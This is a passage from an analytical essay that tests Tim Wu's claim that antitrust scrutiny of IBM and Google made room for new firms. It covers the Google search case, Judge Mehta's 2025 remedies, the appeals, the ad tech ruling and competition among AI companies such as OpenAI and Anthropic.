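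The technology writer M.G. Siegler objects that Internet Explorer became dominant despite the case, with about 94 percent of the market in 2004. I don't think this refutes the claim about Google, because a browser with that share is what Microsoft would have needed to block Google. Siegler's stronger point is that Microsoft understood the importance of search too late. Microsoft attacked Netscape because it saw the company as a threat. If it didn't see Google as one, it would have left Google alone even without the lawsuit.

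In *The New Trustbusters Are Coming for Big Tech*, Hazlett (2019) ridicules the idea that Google "would have been nipped in the bud" without the Microsoft case, but he doesn't examine what Microsoft did about Google. In an earlier law journal article, *Microsoft's Internet Exploration*, he cites the boom in investment in internet and software companies as proof that Microsoft was not deterring entry. But investors may have been counting on the government to restrain Microsoft, so the boom is consistent with either view.

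There is some evidence that antitrust enforcement in general helps start-ups. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) finds that after the government closed antitrust field offices, venture-backed start-ups received less investment and applied for 12.5 to 17.2 percent fewer patents. This makes it more plausible that investors care whether enforcers are watching the incumbents, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft would have blocked Google.

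### Choosing a case

In the 2019 paper, Wu bases his advice to enforcers on the IBM case. He wants them to look for a dominant firm that controls, or could control, several possible industries. He suggests that a monopoly on sidewalks is worse than a monopoly on shoes because many other businesses depend on sidewalks. He also wants enforcers to pay particular attention to ties between products, even when the two products look like one at the time, as computers and software did in the 1960s. The growth in telephone equipment makers after 1984 fits this advice well.

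When a few firms manage to sell a product that a dominant firm bundles with another, Wu also treats their small market as a sign of suppressed growth. A few firms were selling software profitably in 1968, and an enforcer might have guessed that many more could. But Wu also writes that there was little demand for independent software then. A market can be small because a dominant firm is holding it back or because few people want the product, and he offers no way to tell which is true before bringing a case. It is easier to check whether competitors are already trying to enter the market, as MCI was when the government sued AT&T in 1974.

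Wu next recommends that enforcers ask for the strongest remedy. He argues that IBM was careful because it feared dissolution, and that a case that begins by seeking only a consent decree might have no effect on conduct. Picker's advice to enforcers in 2024 was "Bring the cases. Settle the cases. Focus on the next." The government can follow both recommendations by demanding a breakup and then accepting less, but companies may come to expect this. In 1949 the government demanded a breakup of AT&T, and seven years later it accepted a settlement based largely on AT&T's own proposal.

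Wu tells enforcers not to worry too much about legal costs, which run to millions of dollars when billions or trillions may be at stake. That is reasonable about lawyers' bills, but the harm a case does to the company may be larger. Wu recognizes this harm, calling IBM "arguably, a reduced entity" during its case, although it remained very profitable and its stock price quadrupled. Because a case weakens its target, he says, enforcers need some confidence that competitors will use the room it creates, so timing is "all-important".

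It is hard to see how anyone could follow that last piece of advice. Much of the room IBM left was valuable because of the microprocessor, which did not exist when Ramsey Clark signed the complaint.

### When scrutiny does harm

Langlois thinks the damage can be much worse than Wu allows, and his example of General Motors directly challenges the advice about seeking breakups. GM faced antitrust suits throughout the twentieth century. Its divisions, such as Chevrolet and Buick, corresponded to formerly separate companies, so a court could have separated them fairly easily. In 1965 GM merged more than a dozen body and assembly plants into a single division. The brands began to share parts and became less distinctive, and some of the merged plants, including Lordstown in Ohio, became notorious for labor unrest.

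IBM had reacted to the same kind of threat in the opposite way, by setting up independent units such as the one that built the PC. Enforcers who demand a breakup evidently can't count on the reaction they want.

Langlois's evidence about GM's motives is no clearer than Wu's about IBM's. Langlois acknowledges that GM also expected the merger to make it more efficient. He concluded that IBM, which had both legal and commercial reasons to unbundle its software, would have done so even without the legal pressure, but he does not apply the same reasoning to GM.

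His other main example is the 1958 decree that settled an antitrust case against the electronics company RCA. RCA agreed to a pool of patents that American firms could use free if they contributed some of their own. It could still charge foreign companies, so it licensed its technology aggressively abroad. By 1960 Japan accounted for about 80 percent of its royalties, and as many as 82 Japanese electronics firms were licensing its patents.

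RCA's incentive is clear, although Langlois gives no figures from before the decree to show how much changed. The licenses helped new firms, but those firms were Japanese. That is a poor result by Wu's standard, since he defends antitrust as a form of industrial policy, but it was not obviously bad for Americans who wanted to buy a radio or a television.

Wu's 2024 essay includes an example of the opposite mistake. In 1996 the Clinton White House supported Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas, apparently because it wanted an American company large enough to compete with Airbus. Wu says the merger made Boeing "oversize and ossified." Boeing did have troubles later, but because the decision Wu criticizes was about a merger, we can't learn from it what a monopolization case would have done to Boeing, or whether any new aircraft maker was ready to take its place.

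## Google under scrutiny and the entry of AI firms, 2020 to 2026

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020 for monopolizing internet search. Google was paying Apple, Samsung and other companies to make its search engine the default on their devices, and it spent more than $26 billion on these payments in 2021. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the contracts had illegally protected a monopoly. By then millions of people were asking chatbots questions they once typed into Google. Chatbots are AI programs that answer in conversation, and the best known was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI.

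Wu thinks the lawsuit helped make room for such companies. He published his paper in 2019, too early to discuss them, so he has made the argument in newspaper essays and interviews, with much less evidence than he collected on IBM.

### What Wu claims about Gemini

Wu's August 2024 essay was mostly about what the court should do next. He warned that merely ending the payments might help Google by saving it money. He preferred making Google sell its Chrome browser and Android phone system, which he called "choke points" because people get other companies' software through them. Alternatively, the court could order Google to give anyone free access to all its AI technology and training data.

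Wu compared the second idea to AT&T's 1956 decree, but the decree is a poor guide to what his order would have done. It did little for newcomers in AT&T's own industry, and it covered inventions that AT&T had already published as patents. Wu's order would have required Google to give secret models and data to direct competitors.

A year later, days before Mehta's decision on remedies, Wu wrote in the *New York Times* that the case had already changed the industry. He argued that Google had been operating with "the proverbial policeman at the elbow" and would otherwise "surely" have offered Apple and others billions of dollars to feature its chatbot, Gemini, as it had for search. In his account, Apple felt free to choose ChatGPT for the iPhone, and officials at Perplexity, an AI search start-up, also noticed a new openness.

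Siegler's *Google Lost a Search Antitrust Case. Will Gemini Take the Blame?* quotes the essay at length and disputes most of it. He thinks Google fell behind because it "couldn't get out of their own way", despite employing the people who invented the underlying technology. He also says Wu misread the testimony of Apple executive Eddy Cue. Cue had talked about adding AI search companies to the Safari browser, which was separate from the ChatGPT deal. Apple executives said they picked ChatGPT because it was the leading product at the time. Siegler discloses that he spent more than a decade at Google's venture fund, but he seems to be right about Apple.

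Wu's account also leaves out Samsung. At the remedies hearing in April 2025, a Google executive testified that Google had begun paying Samsung that January to install Gemini on its phones, only months after Mehta ruled against Google's search payments. Scrutiny may have affected the terms Google offered, but it evidently did not stop Google from paying for placement.

Google changed its existing contracts before Mehta ordered any remedy, telling him that it had removed the provisions he found exclusionary. This is probably the best evidence that the case altered Google's conduct. But unlike IBM, which decided to unbundle its software before the government sued, Google made this change after losing at trial and then used it to argue that the court needed to do little more.

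### The order of events

OpenAI started in 2015, and eight Google employees published the transformer, the design on which modern language models depend, in 2017. The lawsuit came in 2020, so it cannot explain either event.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was founded in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The suit against Google was pending by then, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it helped either company. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, not Google. The suit could have encouraged investors by making Google less likely to crush a new competitor, but nobody has cited an investor who said so.

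The suit is more likely to have influenced what Google did once these companies existed, including whether it tried to buy them. In a December 2025 interview in Chicago Booth Review, *Are Big Tech's Regulators 'Cowards'?*, Wu said that without antitrust scrutiny "somebody tries to buy OpenAI". He compared Google to Kronos, the Greek god who ate his children to stop them from overthrowing him. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, for $650 million in 2014 and hired as many of the field's scientists as it could.

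Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, makes a similar claim. He told Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, that the lawsuits had tied Google down like Gulliver and kept it from a series of disruptive takeovers.

This is plausible, since any lawyer would have warned against bidding for OpenAI while Google was on trial for monopolizing search. But the claim needs an example of a purchase that Google considered and dropped for legal reasons. For IBM, Wu at least had Bill Lowe's recollection of why the company turned down a share of Microsoft. Wu's example in the interview is Microsoft, which came close to acquiring OpenAI but was not the defendant in the search case.

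### The chatbot Google kept back

Showalter and Edelson explain Google's late start without reference to antitrust. They argue that technology monopolists invent new things but hold them back, or release them only as additions to their dominant product. Google released BERT, an early transformer model, in 2018. It trained a more advanced one, LaMDA, in 2020 and kept it inside the company. According to press reports they cite, Google's leaders feared a chatbot would damage its reputation. A chatbot was also hard to fit into a business built on search advertising, and Google had few customers to gain because it already had nearly all the search market.

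The lead engineers on LaMDA quit in frustration in 2021. After ChatGPT appeared, Google called back its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and took only four months to release a chatbot of its own, Bard, which it later renamed Gemini. (Showalter and Edelson at one point date ChatGPT to 20 November 2023, which would put it eight months after Bard. Elsewhere they correctly have it in late 2022.)

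So a competitor forced the release, not an enforcer. Showalter and Edelson credit antitrust cases with opening up IBM and AT&T, and Showalter works for the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, so they had good reason to credit the Google suit as well if they had found evidence for it.

Legal caution could still have added to Google's reluctance, because a company facing trial has more to lose from an embarrassing product. But Google had the transformer for three years before the government sued, and it released no chatbot in that time either. If the suit lengthened the delay, it helped OpenAI by keeping a useful product from the public, which is a less favorable account of antitrust scrutiny than Wu's.

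Wu's 2025 essay proposed judging whatever remedy Mehta chose by whether people would leave companies like Google to start new ones. That test had already been met before any remedy existed. According to Showalter and Edelson, everyone who wrote the transformer paper had left Google for an AI start-up by 2023, a year before Mehta found Google liable.

### Mehta's remedy

Mehta announced his decision on 2 September 2025 in a *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He refused to order Google to sell Chrome, or to sell Android later if other measures failed, because Google had not used either product to carry out its illegal restraints. He also let Google keep paying for default placement because he thought a ban would do serious and in some cases "crippling" harm to the companies that received the money.

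He did forbid exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Gemini. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini to get its app store, or stop them from offering a competing chatbot. Its payments for placement may not depend on keeping a product in place for more than a year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how people use its results, and sell them search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. The order lasts six years, and a technical committee helps enforce it.

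Google objected that AI products were outside the case. Mehta disagreed, and in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that December, he applied the order to AI products one of whose main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics. The government's broader definition would have covered AI features of Google Photos and Gmail that have nothing to do with search. Mehta also named OpenAI among the companies that should have no trouble requalifying each year for Google's data. OpenAI therefore stands to benefit directly from the case, whether or not the case helped it earlier.

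AI was also a major reason the remedy was mild. "The emergence of GenAI [generative AI] changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote. No witness at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing focused on them. Mehta noted that investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that might displace search.

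Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025) objected that the threat to Google from AI chatbots was still small. Google had 89.89 percent of the world search market in August 2025, and by one estimate it handled 373 times as many searches as ChatGPT. Mehta acknowledged that no competitor had yet taken market share from Google and that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines.

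Mehta's reasoning is awkward for Wu. If the AI companies owed some of their room to grow to Google's fear of the court, their success was a poor reason to reduce that fear. If they would have grown anyway, Mehta had good grounds for restraint and Wu's claim about the suit is wrong. Mehta did not have to decide which was true, and nothing in his opinion suggests that he considered the question.

Wu was unsure what the order would achieve. In WBHM's *What does the Google antitrust ruling mean for the future of AI?*, he asked whether Google would be allowed to use the techniques that had won it search to win AI too. He also wondered whether the technical committee would be like "a parole officer" Google had to see every month or so, or whether the court was finished with the matter.

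Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reported that Mehta said he was prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not substantially recover. That threat gives Google a reason to be careful even in conduct the order permits.

### Apple changes its mind

In January 2026, four months after the remedy decision, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would power Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Ramzanali and Thayer, who filed a brief urging the appeals court to order stronger remedies, said Google was buying distribution before its rivals could, as it had in search.

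They do not give the terms, but press reports in late 2025 said Apple was paying Google for the model. If so, Google was selling technology rather than buying placement, and the comparison with the search contracts fails.

The agreement counts against Wu's argument in either case. He had attributed Apple's choice of ChatGPT to pressure on Google, yet Apple chose Gemini while Google was still under a court order with appeals ahead. Siegler's explanation fits better. Apple seems to have picked the strongest product it could get on both occasions. In November 2025 Google had released Gemini 3, which was good enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT.

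### The appeals and the advertising case

Both sides appealed Mehta's rulings. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but bar Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the finding, and argued in October that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December.

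Google had meanwhile lost a second monopolization case, over the technology that places advertisements on websites. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell its advertising exchange and the software that publishers use to offer advertising space. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to change its conduct but did not require a sale. Montoya (2026) thinks, in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, that the two rulings together change very little about Google's monopolies.

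With Brinkema's decision, federal enforcers had failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. This matters for Wu's theory because he thinks IBM behaved cautiously because it feared the court would break it up. Amazon and Apple still face monopolization trials, but their lawyers can now tell them that a breakup is unlikely even if they lose.

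Lynn called the judges cowardly. In the same conversation with Hendrix, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton put more of the blame on the enforcers. He said they had concentrated on proving a violation and had too few engineers to answer Google's claim that separating its systems was nearly impossible. His explanation is more useful because the government can hire engineers before the next case.

### Whether the new firms can compete

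The AI market looked competitive in 2026. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* described it as "less like a coronation than a street fight", with OpenAI ahead among consumers and Anthropic apparently ahead among businesses. Ramzanali and Thayer, who fear Google's power, cite an estimate that supports this view. It put Google's share of what software developers paid for access to AI models at 21 percent as of December 2025, and the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 67 percent.

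These figures cannot show that antitrust scrutiny was unnecessary, because the new firms grew while Google was a defendant, just as the software industry grew while IBM was one.

The new firms are also not fully independent. Google is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers of computing power, and OpenAI has begun to rent computers from Google too. Ramzanali and Thayer conclude that Google profits whichever firm wins. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees such arrangements as a sensible division of labor. The big companies supply money and data centers, the start-ups supply expertise, and most start-ups deal with several big companies without promising exclusivity to any.

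The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic, which evidently wanted to keep Google's money, objected, and in March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for notice of new investments. Mehta rejected the notice requirement too, because it had no connection to Google's offense. The forced sale was meant to protect new firms from Google, but Anthropic, one of the most successful of them, would have lost a major backer.

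Google can also add AI to products people already use, which the new firms cannot do on nearly the same scale. It added AI summaries to the top of its search results, and by May 2026 more than 43 percent of searches returned one. Gemini reached a billion monthly users in August, within days of OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT had done so. Mehta's order does not forbid these additions, because he rejected a rule against Google favoring its own products.

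This is the closest Google came in these years to IBM's bundling of software with computers, and Google did it while the government was watching. The difference between the two complaints may explain why. IBM's lawyers worried about bundling because the government had accused IBM of it. The government's complaint against Google was about paying for default placement, so Google had less reason to worry about what it did on its own pages.

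Wu's 2025 book *The Age of Extraction* warns that platforms become so convenient that leaving is difficult, then take more and more from the people who depend on them. AI could make this worse if users become emotionally attached to it. The warning applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Google.

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) point out that many start-ups build their products on models rented from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which all sell products that compete with their customers'. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Windsurf, which made a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Wheeler want laws to stop model makers from refusing, slowing or overcharging customers because those customers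 compete with them.

Anthropic's decision was ordinary for a company whose customer might soon belong to its main rival. Windsurf could still rent models from others, but its choices were limited because the other two leading suppliers were Google and that rival, which was reportedly trying to buy Windsurf.
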